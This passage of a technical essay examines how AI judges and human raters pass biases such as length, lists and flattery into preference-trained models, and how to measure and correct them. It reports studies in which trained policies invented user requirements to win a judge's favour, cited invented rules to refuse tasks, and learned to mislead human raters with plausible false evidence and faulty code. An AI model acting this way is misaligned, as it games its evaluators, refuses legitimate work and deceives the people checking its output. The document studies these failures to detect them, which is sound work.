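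Copying gpt-oss-120b's reasoning had apparently given the small judge some of the same weaknesses, so a policy that learned to exploit one could exploit the other. The judges' rates of agreement with gpt-oss-120b did not predict this. The 14-billion-parameter judge that used written criteria agreed with gpt-oss-120b more often than the 4-billion-parameter judge that copied its reasoning, but only the 4-billion-parameter judge produced a policy that gpt-oss-120b rated highly.

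The researchers also tested the answers on Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a reference model. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder technical questions. They then trained another Llama policy with a judge that compared answers in pairs. It scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical questions, close to OpenAI's much stronger o3 on both. Its answers attributed extra requirements to the user and then met them, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat those requirements as real. The scores included the benchmark's style control, which cannot adjust for invented instructions.

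GPT-4.1 had no role in labelling or training, so it counts as held out by the usual definition, but both evaluators come from OpenAI. Arena-Hard-V2 can also use Gemini 2.5 as a judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 because its versions are easier to track, and they also used it for the complete benchmark results in their appendix. The experiment therefore did not test whether a judge from another developer would have rejected the answers. It shows that changing the model, prompt and scoring format within one company was not enough to catch a problem that a person would have noticed immediately after reading a few answers.

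This is an extreme case. The policies trained from two Qwen models did not do as well on Arena-Hard, and ordinary preference training on a fixed set of labels gives a policy much less opportunity to search for a judge's weaknesses. A shared bias toward lists would also be harder to spot than a refusal to do the task.

### A gain that survived a change of judge

Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*. Their agent, which runs on GPT-5.4, searches a collection of documents and writes a report with citations. GPT-5.5 repeatedly rewrote the agent's instructions, and smaller OpenAI models scored the reports, mainly on whether each citation was relevant and supported the claim. Every model came from OpenAI, so the judges could have been rewarding a style that OpenAI models share.

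On 500 new tasks, the average score rose from 0.702 to 0.781, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then rescored 12 of these tasks with Claude Opus 4.8 from Anthropic. On those 12 tasks, the gain was 0.129 under Claude and 0.069 under the OpenAI judges. One of the researchers also labelled 48 claims and their citations without seeing the judges' verdicts. Claude and the OpenAI judge each agreed with the researcher on 80.0% of the usable pairs about whether the source supported the claim. On relevance, Claude agreed with the researcher on 91.1% and the OpenAI judge on 77.8%.

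If bias toward OpenAI models had produced the whole gain, the gain should have shrunk when Claude was the judge. It was higher instead, at 0.129, but Claude judged only 12 tasks. Based on the spread of results across the full 500 tasks, the standard error of an average gain over 12 tasks is about 0.09, so Claude's result is compatible with no gain at all. It also gives no reason to think that the OpenAI judges underrated the improvement. The main evidence for the gain is still the 500-task result, and Claude's scores are a weak check that the gain doesn't come from judges favoring their own model family.

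This setting is also easier for judges than general chat. Deciding whether a page supports a claim depends less on taste than deciding which of two explanations is better, and the score included mechanical checks, such as whether a cited page existed. The researchers changed instructions rather than training a model on preferences. Their result makes it more plausible that a gain on well-defined criteria will remain when a judge from another model family does the scoring, but it provides little evidence about a policy that has learned to write longer answers.

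The study also measured the effect of choosing the best version. The winning instructions beat the originals by 0.202 on the 24 tasks used to select them, but by only 0.079 on the 500 new tasks. The researchers attribute most of the difference to luck in a small, noisy selection. Scoring new tasks with the same judges removes that luck but not the judges' biases.

### How many judges a panel is worth

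If one outside judge might share the bias, a team could use several and average their scores. The benefit depends on how strongly their errors correlate. Suppose $n$ judges have errors of equal variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of every pair correlate at $r$. The variance of their average error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2\,[1 + (n-1)r]}{n}$$

Independent judges would achieve the same variance with

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

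judges, which is the effective size of the panel. Five judges with a correlation of 0.6 count as $5/3.4$, or about 1.5. Adding more helps very little, because the effective number can never exceed $1/r$:

| Judges on the panel | $r = 0$ | $r = 0.3$ | $r = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| No limit | No limit | 3.3 | 1.7 |

A correlation of 0.6 is realistic for some tasks. The 60% agreement on Helm is a different quantity and can't be used in this formula. Kim, Garg and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, and compared the models' ratings with their own. For models from different companies, deviations from the human ratings correlated at about 0.65, which would make a panel of five worth about 1.4 independent judges. This correlation may overstate the problem, because a mistake in a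 human rating makes every model appear to deviate in the same direction.

The formula describes errors that vary from one answer to the next. Averaging doesn't reduce a constant bias that all the judges share. In the simple model of a judge used earlier, if five judges each put an undue weight of 0.8 on length, so does their average. If one of the five doesn't have the bias, the average weight is still 0.64. A panel removes a bias only if some judges err in the opposite direction, for example when some overvalue lists and others undervalue them.

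This explains why panels can be more consistent than single judges without being more accurate. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges keep the same preference when two answers swap places, and whether their preferences across six answers are logically consistent. Panels improved consistency by up to 15%. But a panel that always picked the longest answer would be perfectly consistent despite its bias. Rao and Callison-Burch compared panels with human labels instead, and found that no panel that took the median verdict was reliably more accurate than the best single judge.

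Reporting each judge's win rate separately is more useful than reporting only the average. If four judges favor the corrected policy and one strongly opposes it, the average hides a disagreement worth investigating.

### When high agreement is a warning sign

Agreement among judges from several model families can be weak evidence that their labels are sound, though researchers often cite it. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) inadvertently give a good example in *Alignment Tampering*. They trained a model to give both helpful, safe answers that kept mentioning "AI" and poor answers that usually didn't. GPT-4.1 ranked four of the model's answers to each prompt, and the best and worst became a training pair. "AI" appeared only in the winning answer in 41.2% of pairs, and only in the losing answer in 0.12%. After preference training, the share of answers containing it rose from 19% to nearly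 100%.

To check GPT-4.1's rankings, the researchers compared them with those of two models from other developers. The rankings correlated moderately with GPT-4.1's, at 0.48 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.51 for Claude Haiku 4.5 (Kendall's tau, where 1 means identical order). But both models almost always agreed with GPT-4.1 on the pairs that taught the policy its odd habit, in which GPT-4.1 had ranked an answer with the keyword first and one without it last. Gemini agreed on 99.8% of these pairs and Claude on 99.4%.

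In this case, the judges did not share a preference for the keyword. When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the keyword 79.4% of the time. In the human annotators' labels, only the winner contained the keyword in 36.1% of pairs and only the loser in 1.3%, much the same pattern as in GPT-4.1's labels. The judges agreed because the answers with the keyword were better, and the training picked up both the quality and the keyword. Still, if all three judges had favored the word "AI", they would have agreed on these pairs just as often. Near-unanimity shows that the answers differ in something every judge responds to, which could be quality, a shared bias or both.

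Agreement between two judges is easier to interpret on pairs that people consider equally good, where unbiased judges should agree about half the time. If each judge independently picks the longer answer 95% of the time, they agree on $0.95^2 + 0.05^2$, or 90.5%, of pairs. Such high agreement must come from something that people either overlooked or didn't value, so the next step is to find out what the preferred answers have in common.

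### What to conclude from a held-out judge

Suppose a corrected policy's win rate rises from 50% to 65% under a judge related to its training, and from 50% to 57% under a held-out judge. In log-odds, the gains are 0.62 and 0.28. If the judges are equally precise, subtracting the second gain from the first cancels the change in quality, as in the leakage score, and the difference of 0.34, more than half of the first gain, comes from features that the judges weight differently. The remaining 0.28 is a mixture of better answers and features that the held-out judge overweights. If the gains had matched, we could rule out a bias peculiar to the related judge as the main cause, unless the held-out judge had a different bias of about the same size. The two judges could still share a bias.

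If two judges disagree about which policy is better, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. It may also be due to noise. Feng and colleagues found that even Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 failed to keep consistent preferences in nearly a quarter of difficult cases, where one model had written all the answers. Two versions of a policy are similarly difficult to compare. A team should repeat the judgments with the answers in both orders before trying to explain a disagreement. If it persists, the prompts on which the judges differ are a good place to look for an artifact.

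A gain that vanishes under a held-out judge is a serious warning, but the improvement may still be real. If the held-out judge overvalues length, for example, it can score shorter answers low enough to cancel the improvement. A weak judge that often guesses would also show little change. The team can test for weakness by giving the judge pairs of answers known to differ in quality by about the expected amount. If the judge reliably picks the better answer and has no measurable bias against the features that changed, the original gain was probably specific to the related judge.

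Even then, the missing gain would not show that the debiasing method had failed to remove the artifact. A policy can stop favoring lists without writing better answers, and an unbiased judge should then report no gain.

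## What human evaluation can and cannot settle

AI judges from different developers can share a bias because they learned from similar data. Human evaluators provide a check that doesn't rely on another AI judge. Whether a feature counts as an artifact depends on how much readers value it, so it makes sense to ask them. People can also catch failures that AI judges miss, such as when the Llama policy cited invented rules to refuse its tasks.

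Human raters are not neutral either. AI judges learned some of their preferences from human writing and labels, and a hurried reader can also be impressed by a long, confident answer. If raters share a judge's bias, it also inflates the model's win rate in their ratings.

### What human raters reward besides accuracy

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of crowdworkers to rate answers for overall quality and a different group to mark ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, probably because they take more effort to find.

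The researchers then used hidden instructions to make models sound either assertive or cautious, and checked a sample of the answers themselves. Crowdworkers missed factual errors, and missed more in assertive answers. By the researchers' count, the cautious answers contained fewer factual errors than ordinary ones, but crowdworkers thought they contained more. Quality scores correlated with assertiveness at 0.68, although good answers may simply sound more confident.

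Training can make this weakness worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning, with rewards that imitated human judgment, to train small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Raters then had three minutes to check an answer or ten to check a program, and were paid more for correct verdicts. They didn't know whether the work came from the model before or after training.

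| Task | Source of the reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions | Human verdicts on similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | Two simple tests, like those raters wrote | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. Raters spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds against 540), so they hadn't become careless. The trained models had become better at inventing plausible evidence and at writing faulty programs that passed the raters' own tests. When the researchers instead rewarded actual correctness, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

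The models were small and were tested on two tasks, and raters with more time might have caught more errors. But the models never interacted with the raters during training. They learned to exploit a reward that resembled human judgment, and the same tricks then misled people. A policy trained on an AI judge's labels could also mislead people wherever they share the judge's weakness.

Human verdicts are also inconsistent. Feng and colleagues gave people the same swapped-answer test they gave AI judges. On complex tasks, people contradicted themselves on about a third of pairs, more often than the best AI judges did on difficult cases.

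Voters may also care about something that a researcher's measure leaves out. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025) compared people's votes on answers from models that search the web with an automatic score for how many relevant facts each answer contained. When voters chose a winner, the fact score favored the same answer 54% of the time, and many of the other cases were near-ties on facts. GPT-4.1 produced the fact scores, so the disagreements don't show that voters ignored substance. One user typed only "Potatoes" but presumably knew what they wanted. They preferred an answer about cooking, while the fact score favored one about history and nutrition.

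### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

Chatbot Arena is the largest public source of such votes. A visitor types any prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site then reveals the models' names. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng et al., 2024) explains how the site turns these votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each language model a strength. The gap between two models' strengths determines the chance that one beats the other, just as the gap between two answers' rewards determines the chance that one answer beats the other.

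The fitting procedure finds the strengths that best explain all the votes, so two models can be compared even if they were rarely paired. A gap of 0.2 in strength gives the stronger model a 55% chance of winning. The site pairs closely matched models more often, because those comparisons need more votes, and then reweights the votes to correct for the uneven sampling.

Style control adds the answers' appearance to the regression. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, use four features: length in tokens and the numbers of headers, bold elements and lists. The predicted result becomes

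$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big), \qquad z_{\text{length}} = \frac{\ell_A-\ell_B}{\ell_A+\ell_B}$$

where $\beta$ is a model's strength after the adjustment, $z_k$ is the difference in feature $k$, and $\gamma_k$ is that feature's effect on votes. Dividing by the combined length makes the difference relative. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02 on this scale, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33.

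With style control, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of 2024, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Length had by far the largest effect. These results suggest that voters reward length and formatting, but they don't show how much of that reward is undeserved. As Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang point out, working through a reasoning problem step by step can make an answer both longer and better, and their regression cannot separate the two effects.

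GPT-4o-mini's high rank may also have had causes other than style. The Interconnects article *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* looked at individual votes and found that GPT-4o-mini tended to use lists and line breaks, and that Claude refused too many requests. Adjusting for lists doesn't remove the effect of refusals, and a refusal may be a legitimate reason to prefer the other model.

LMArena later noticed that new models sounded more emotional, and its *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji counts and the sentiment of the answer to the style adjustment. Until then, the style-controlled ranking had still reflected any preference voters had for emojis and cheerfulness.

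According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), some developers tested several private versions of a model on the site and disclosed only selected results. The paper also found that developers received very unequal shares of the voting data, and that having more of this data can help a model score better. As with AI judges, disclosing only the best of several scores rewards luck and favors the versions that best suit the voters' tastes.

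Those tastes can also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) studies rising standards among the site's voters. A team comparing a policy before and after debiasing should therefore collect both sets of human verdicts at the same time.

### Checking a metric against people who share its bias

Researchers often defend an automatic metric by showing that it ranks models as people do. AlpacaEval, for example, reports that its rankings agree with Chatbot Arena's. This defense is weak if people share the bias the metric is supposed to remove.

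Suppose a judge puts an undue weight of 0.8 on length and human voters put 0.4 on it. A wordy policy is slightly better than the reference model ($q = 0.2$) and writes longer answers, with a length difference of 1. A concise policy is better still ($q = 0.4$) and matches the reference in length. These are their win rates:

| Who scores the answers | Wordy policy | Concise policy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, uncorrected | 73.1% | 59.9% |
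| Human voters | 64.6% | 59.9% |
| Judge, fully corrected for length | 55.0% | 59.9% |

The uncorrected judge agrees with the voters about which policy is better, and both are wrong. The fully corrected judge is right, but it appears to have become less accurate because it disagrees with the voters. A judge corrected only halfway, to a weight of 0.4, would match the voters exactly.

High agreement with people is therefore good evidence that a metric predicts their votes. To show that the metric measures quality unaffected by the artifact, researchers need human verdicts that the artifact could not easily have influenced.

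### A human study that tests the correction

The most direct study compares the policy before and after correction. Both versions answer the same new prompts, and raters see each pair of answers in random order without knowing which version wrote which. This is better than comparing each version with a third model because it measures the change in a single comparison.

Raters should answer separate questions about whether an answer is correct and whether they like it. Hosking and colleagues found that a bad general impression can affect judgments about errors. Crowdworkers marked an answer as less factual when it belonged to a different prompt, although the instructions told them to judge facts independently of the prompt. Having different people answer the two questions is safer. Those who check correctness need relevant expertise, access to sources and time to use them, while those who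 say which answer they like should resemble the policy's users.

Some of the pairs should also match in length and formatting, so that an evaluator's taste in either can hardly affect the verdict. Matching is difficult when the correction has greatly shortened the answers, because the pairs that happen to match may come mostly from simple questions that both versions answer in a sentence. The team can have each version write several answers per prompt and, without looking at content, pair the two answers, one from each version, that are closest in length and layout. This gives more matched pairs, but the selected answers may be unusual for the policy that wrote them, so the study should also report results for ordinary pairs.

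Suppose raters find the two versions equally accurate and like them equally on matched pairs, but choose the corrected version only 42% of the time on ordinary pairs. The content is probably as good as before, and people prefer the extra length or the lists. That preference could be superficial, or the lists could have made the answers easier to use. Asking people which answer they like cannot settle this, but measuring how quickly and accurately they find a fact in each answer might.

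Even a careful human evaluation mainly shows whether the answers got better or worse. A model can improve in other ways and keep its bias, so the team still has to measure the bias itself.

### The cost of detecting a small difference

Suppose the corrected policy's true win rate against the old one is 55%, and a team wants an 80% chance of distinguishing it from 50% at the usual 5% significance level. The required number of comparisons is

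$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5\times0.5}+0.84\sqrt{0.55\times0.45}}{0.55-0.50}\right)^2 \approx 780$$

Detecting a true win rate of 60% would take about 190 comparisons, but detecting 52% would take about 4,900. Feng and colleagues found that graduate-level researchers took 10.4 minutes to compare two answers written by the same model. At that speed, 780 comparisons take about 135 hours, not including a thorough fact-check.

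The comparisons also have to be independent. Three ratings of each of 260 pairs give 780 verdicts, but raters often respond to the same features of a pair. If their verdicts on a pair correlate at 0.4, the 780 verdicts carry about as much information as 433 independent ones. Extra ratings per pair still help identify raters' mistakes, but collecting those ratings on new prompts instead usually gives a more precise win rate.

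If a debiasing method only removes an artifact, the best win rate to hope for is close to 50%, and the team has to show that quality did not fall. With 780 comparisons, an observed win rate of 50% has a margin of error of 3.5 points, so the true rate could be 47%. A smaller study that finds "no significant difference" may have missed a considerable drop in quality.

Repeating the study later is also difficult. *EuroExec* (2026), which used experts to evaluate models on business decisions, notes that a different group would produce different numbers and that a team can lose access to its experts. A team that expects to test several corrections should have the same people rate all of them in one round.

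### Correcting many AI judgments with a few human ones

An AI judge can score thousands of pairs cheaply. Prediction-powered inference uses a small human sample to estimate the judge's average error and subtracts it from the large sample's result:

$$\hat\theta = \bar{J}_{\text{all}} + \big(\bar{H}_{\text{labelled}} - \bar{J}_{\text{labelled}}\big)$$

Here $\bar{J}_{\text{all}}$ is the judge's win rate on all prompts, and the other two terms are the human and AI win rates on the prompts that people also labelled. Suppose the judge gives a corrected policy a 75% win rate on 2,000 prompts. On the 200 that people also labelled, the human win rate is 56% and the judge's is 74%. The judge's rate is 18 points too high on those 200, so the corrected estimate is 75 − 18, or 57%.

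The 2,000 AI judgments may add little precision to the estimate. Suppose the judge wrongly favors the policy on 44 of the 200 prompts and wrongly rejects it on 8, which produces the 18-point gap. The standard error of the estimate is then 3.4 points. The 200 human labels alone would give 56% with a standard error of 3.5 points, so the AI judgments reduce the standard error by only about 0.1 points.

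A refined version takes a weighted average of the corrected estimate and the human-only estimate, with the weight chosen to minimize the error. Here it gives about 56.5%, with a standard error of 3.1 points. Without the AI judge, people would have had to label about 254 prompts instead of 200 to reach the same precision.

People must label a random sample of the prompts. If they check only the judge's verdicts that look most suspicious, the measured error will be larger than the average error. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) tested this kind of correction with human labels for a random 5% to 40% of the items.

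Correcting an AI judge's results to match human ratings also carries over the raters' biases. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adjusts a judge's results for how often it accepts good answers and rejects bad ones. One experiment used Chatbot Arena votes as the ground truth, so a correction based on those votes would keep whatever length bias the voters had.

### Why each policy needs its own correction

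A team might measure the judge's error once, on the original policy, and reuse it for every later version. This fails because debiasing changes the features that cause the error. The three invented policies from earlier, all equally good, illustrate the problem:

| Policy | Judge's win rate | Unbiased win rate | Judge's error | Estimate using the first policy's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 75.4% | 55.0% | +20.4 | 55.0% |
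| Length removed | 57.9% | 55.0% | +2.9 | 37.5% |
| Length replaced by lists | 75.0% | 55.0% | +20.0 | 54.6% |

The reused correction subtracts credit for length that the second policy no longer receives, so a harmless change looks very harmful. The correction works for the third policy only because the credit for lists happens to be about as large as the old credit for length. If the team had measured the error on the second policy and used it to correct the result for the third, their estimate would have been 72.1%.

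Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, make the same point more generally. A judge's error can vary so much between models that researchers have to estimate it separately for each one. In an extreme example, the judge's answers serve as the answer key for a set of yes-or-no questions. Every model being tested correctly answers all the questions the judge gets right, plus some that the judge gets wrong. Each of those extra correct answers counts as a mistake, so the judge ranks the models in exactly the reverse order of their true accuracy.

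The team therefore needs human labels for answers from every version it wants to evaluate. To compare the old policy with the new one, it needs people to label pairs that contain an actual answer from each.

### How much human work a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues also proved a limit on how much an AI judge can help. They considered scores with two values, such as win or loss, and estimates that are unbiased and use randomly chosen human labels. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones, AI judgments can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most

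$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

This holds no matter how many answers the judge scores. In the example with 200 human labels, $\rho^2$ is about 0.24, so even with a million AI judgments added, those labels would be at most as informative as about 262 human labels.

Their best-known result is that $\rho^2$ cannot exceed 0.5 if the judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds. The judge can then at most double the effective number of human labels. Many tests of new models meet these conditions. For instance, the limit applies when a judge that is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions marks a model that is right on 85%.

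The condition often doesn't hold when researchers compare two versions of one policy. In the example, the judge agrees with people on 74% of prompts, while the policy wins only 56%, so the factor-of-two limit does not follow. The general formula still applies and often gives a lower limit. For two evenly matched versions and a judge whose errors favor each side equally, $\rho$ is twice the agreement rate minus one. With 80% agreement, the judge can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most 1.56, so the team needs at least about 500 human comparisons instead of 780. With 65% agreement, the maximum is 1.10 and the team still needs about 710. The judge would have to agree with people on more than 85% of these close comparisons to do better than a factor of two. People often agree with each other less than that. Feng and colleagues cite rates of 63% and 66% from two well-known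 datasets.

In experiments by Dorner and colleagues, the savings from using GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench never reached a factor of two, although they came close for some models. On a multiple-choice test, strong judges exceeded that factor only when they graded a much weaker model. Letting a judge give probabilities instead of firm verdicts helped somewhat. Larger savings are possible if judging is much easier than doing the task. That might be true for a judge with a verified solution, but it probably isn't for one choosing the better of two similar chat answers.

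The same limits apply to cheap human raters. If a team treats careful expert labels as the truth and uses crowdworkers to extend them, it also needs to correct the crowdworkers' errors. When the majority of crowdworkers is less accurate than the model being tested, their labels can at most double the value of the expert labels.

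## Testing for a named bias with paired answers

A win rate shows which answers an evaluator, human or AI, prefers. To test directly whether a judge overvalues bullet points, researchers can take an answer, make a second version that differs only in having bullet points, and see which one the judge prefers. The two versions form a counterfactual pair.

Comparing existing answers is less reliable. Suppose a reward model scores cheerful movie reviews higher than angry ones. If the angry reviews also contain more typos, the model may be reacting to the spelling. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) use a similar example in *RATE* to argue that researchers should change the feature they are testing themselves and keep everything else the same.

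### Rewriting an answer twice

Researchers usually have a language model write the second version, and it tends to change more than they asked for. When Reber and colleagues told GPT-4o to alter one feature of a review, it nearly always corrected the typos as well. A reward model might score the rewritten review higher only because of its spelling.

Their solution, also called RATE, is to have the model rewrite the answer a second time. Let $y$ be an answer without the feature, $y_{+}$ a rewrite that adds it, and $y_{+-}$ a rewrite of $y_{+}$ that takes it out again. If $R$ is the reward model's score, the two ways to estimate the feature's effect are

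$$\text{one rewrite: } R(y_{+}) - R(y) \qquad\qquad \text{two rewrites: } R(y_{+}) - R(y_{+-})$$

In the second comparison, GPT-4o has corrected the spelling in both versions, so the effect of the corrections cancels out. If the original answer already has the feature, GPT-4o does the rewrites in the opposite order.

To test this, the researchers chose a feature that should have no effect, whether a review starts with a vowel, and added typos only to the reviews that did. One review with typos scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, and the rewrite scored −5.6, so comparing it with the original suggested that an initial vowel lowered the score by two points. GPT-4o then rewrote the rewrite to start with a vowel again, and it still scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gave the correct effect of zero. Over the whole dataset, the one-rewrite estimate got worse as the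 researchers added more typos, while the two-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

Reber and colleagues prove that the average over many answers is correct under two conditions. The rewriting model must make the same kinds of unwanted change in both directions, and the effect of those changes on the reward model's score must not depend on the feature being tested.

In tests on real reward models, comparing existing answers gave much larger effects of length than RATE did, so part of the reported length bias may come from how researchers measured it. A reward model from the *OffsetBias* project, which aimed to reduce several biases, had improved less on length than that comparison suggested, and may have started to penalize complexity.

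### Five features and seven judges

Bharadwaj and colleagues used RATE to study length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, with 100 questions for each feature. The questions for length, lists and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For flattery, they generated questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they used research questions about language processing, where a good answer has to be specific. GPT-4o wrote all the answers and rewrites.

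Four reward models and three commercial models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) judged the pairs. Three people also judged each pair, and their majority verdict counted. The people were crowdworkers, except for the vagueness pairs, which three of the researchers judged because the questions needed expertise.

The study reports two measures. Skew is the share of pairs on which the judge prefers the version with more of the feature:

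$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} j_i$$

Here $j_i$ is 1 if the judge prefers that version of pair $i$ and 0 otherwise. Miscalibration is the share of pairs on which the judge disagrees with the human majority, whose choice $h_i$ uses the same coding:

$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |j_i - h_i|$$

Both measures are necessary. If a judge and the human raters each choose the version with jargon in half the pairs, but in opposite halves, their skews are equal even though the miscalibration is 100%.

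An unbiased judge would prefer a feature as often as people do, and that rate is often far from 50%. The reward models preferred added jargon 47.5% of the time, which is close to 50% but well above the 20.9% for people. They preferred longer answers 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. If we treat these rates as probabilities, the undue weight in the simple model of a judge used earlier is about 1.2 for jargon and 1.1 for length. The reward models preferred lists 89.5% of the time, but this shows little undue weight because people preferred them about as often.

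Averaged over the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Disagreement was highest for jargon and vagueness, at over 50%. The commercial judges differed most from people on length and vagueness. They also chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models chose it slightly less often than people did.

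Some of the 39.4% is due to disagreement among the human raters. The reported agreement rate for length implies that they were unanimous on only about 16% of the pairs that had a majority, so different raters might have reversed many of the majority verdicts. The comparison of skews is less affected because such reversals partly cancel out.

### What the added counterexamples changed

Bharadwaj and colleagues then fine-tuned the reward models on pairs in which an answer with the added feature loses, using 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 points to 10.0. The changes varied by feature:

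| Feature | Change in skew (points) | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Agreement with people clearly improved only for vagueness and jargon. The models had not favoured flattery or lists more than people did, so the correction made them favour these features less than people do.

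Even the jargon result may be less impressive than it looks. When Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models on counterexamples for length, jargon and vagueness together, the jargon skew fell from 47.5% to just over 23% and miscalibration fell by 15.1 points. Choosing jargon less often could account for nearly all of that fall in miscalibration. Suppose people choose the jargon 20.9% of the time and a judge's choices are unrelated to theirs on each pair. The judge will disagree with people on 48.5% of pairs if it chooses jargon 47.5% of the time, but on 34.3% if it chooses jargon 23% of the time, a drop of 14 points. The models may have learned that jargon usually loses without learning when it helps a reader.

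The reward models also learned from pairs written by GPT-4o and were tested on other pairs it wrote, so they could have learned to spot its particular way of adding jargon. Testing them on jargon added by people or an unrelated model would show whether the correction is more general.

### Labels, judges and policies need separate tests

These experiments tested judges. A project trying to remove an inherited bias also has to test the judge's labels and the answers of the policy trained on them, because both may still show the bias even if the judge passes its test.

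The team can easily check the labels by counting how often the answer with the feature won in pairs where only one answer has it. Among the 2,500 training pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, answers formatted as lists beat answers without them 65.5% of the time. Such an imbalance can teach a policy to write lists even if the judge doesn't overvalue them, because the answers with lists may also be better in other ways.

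Testing the judge can also miss a bias that the model learns from the judge's labels. In the keyword experiment by Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, GPT-4.1 would have passed a test for a bias toward the word "AI", but the policy trained on its labels still learned to use the word in nearly every answer, because the better answers tended to contain it.

Removing a bias from the labels may not remove the matching behavior from the policy, even after retraining. The starting model may already write too many lists, and training on labels that neither favor nor penalize lists doesn't push it to write fewer.

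Training can also amplify a small remaining bias. The corrected reward model of Li and colleagues scored an answer with a list higher than the same answer without one 52.0% of the time. That looks unbiased, and the difference from 50% may be chance. But if 52% of the labels really do favour the list, a policy that started out writing lists half the time would end up writing them 69% of the time, according to the idealized DPO calculation used earlier, with $\beta = 0.1$ and a perfect fit. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how a reward model's sensitivity to a feature affects a policy trained on its scores, and Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train any policies.

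The policy therefore needs its own measurement. The team chooses a fixed set of prompts, has each version of the policy answer them, and counts the feature. The most useful comparison is with a policy trained in the same way on unbiased labels. These numbers are invented:

| Policy | Answers containing a list |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 30% |
| Trained on the biased labels | 68% |
| Trained with the correction | 41% |
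| Trained on unbiased labels | 38% |

The biased labels raised the rate of lists by 30 points more than unbiased labels would have, and the correction removed 27 of those points, or 90%. Unbiased labels also raise the rate, because readers sometimes prefer lists, so comparing the corrected policy only with the starting model would put the remaining bias at 11 points instead of 3. A corrected policy that wrote lists only 20% of the time would have been overcorrected.

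With 500 prompts and independent errors, the 3-point difference between the last two policies has a standard error of about 3.1 points, so the remaining bias could be zero or as much as 9 points. Two training runs on the same labels can also differ by chance, so the team should repeat the training if it can.

Unbiased labels are hard to get. Careful human raters could label the same answer pairs, but their labels would reflect any preference for lists that they share with the judge. The comparison also shows only whether the judge caused the habit. In the keyword experiment, human labels had much the same imbalance as GPT-4.1's, so a policy trained on them would probably have learned the keyword too, and the comparison would have shown little inherited bias. The team should report the rates themselves as well as the share removed.

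The team should also report separate rates for different kinds of prompt, because a policy might use lists at the right rate overall but leave them out of recipes and put them in condolence letters. Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o record whether each question in their training data called for a list, and the team could sort its test prompts the same way.

### Giving the attractive feature to the wrong answer

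When paired answers have the same content, researchers need people to say how much a feature, such as a list, is worth. They can avoid this by starting with a good answer and a bad one and adding the feature to the bad one. A judge that then switches to the bad answer has made a mistake, however much readers like lists.

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* introduces a benchmark of this kind, covering 12 biases and based on human preference data. For stylistic biases, Gemini 2.0 Flash adds the feature to the worse answer and weakens it in the better one. The main measure, the bias sensitivity rate, considers only pairs the judge originally got right:

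$$\text{BSR} = \frac{\text{pairs judged correctly before the change and wrongly after it}}{\text{pairs judged correctly before the change}}$$

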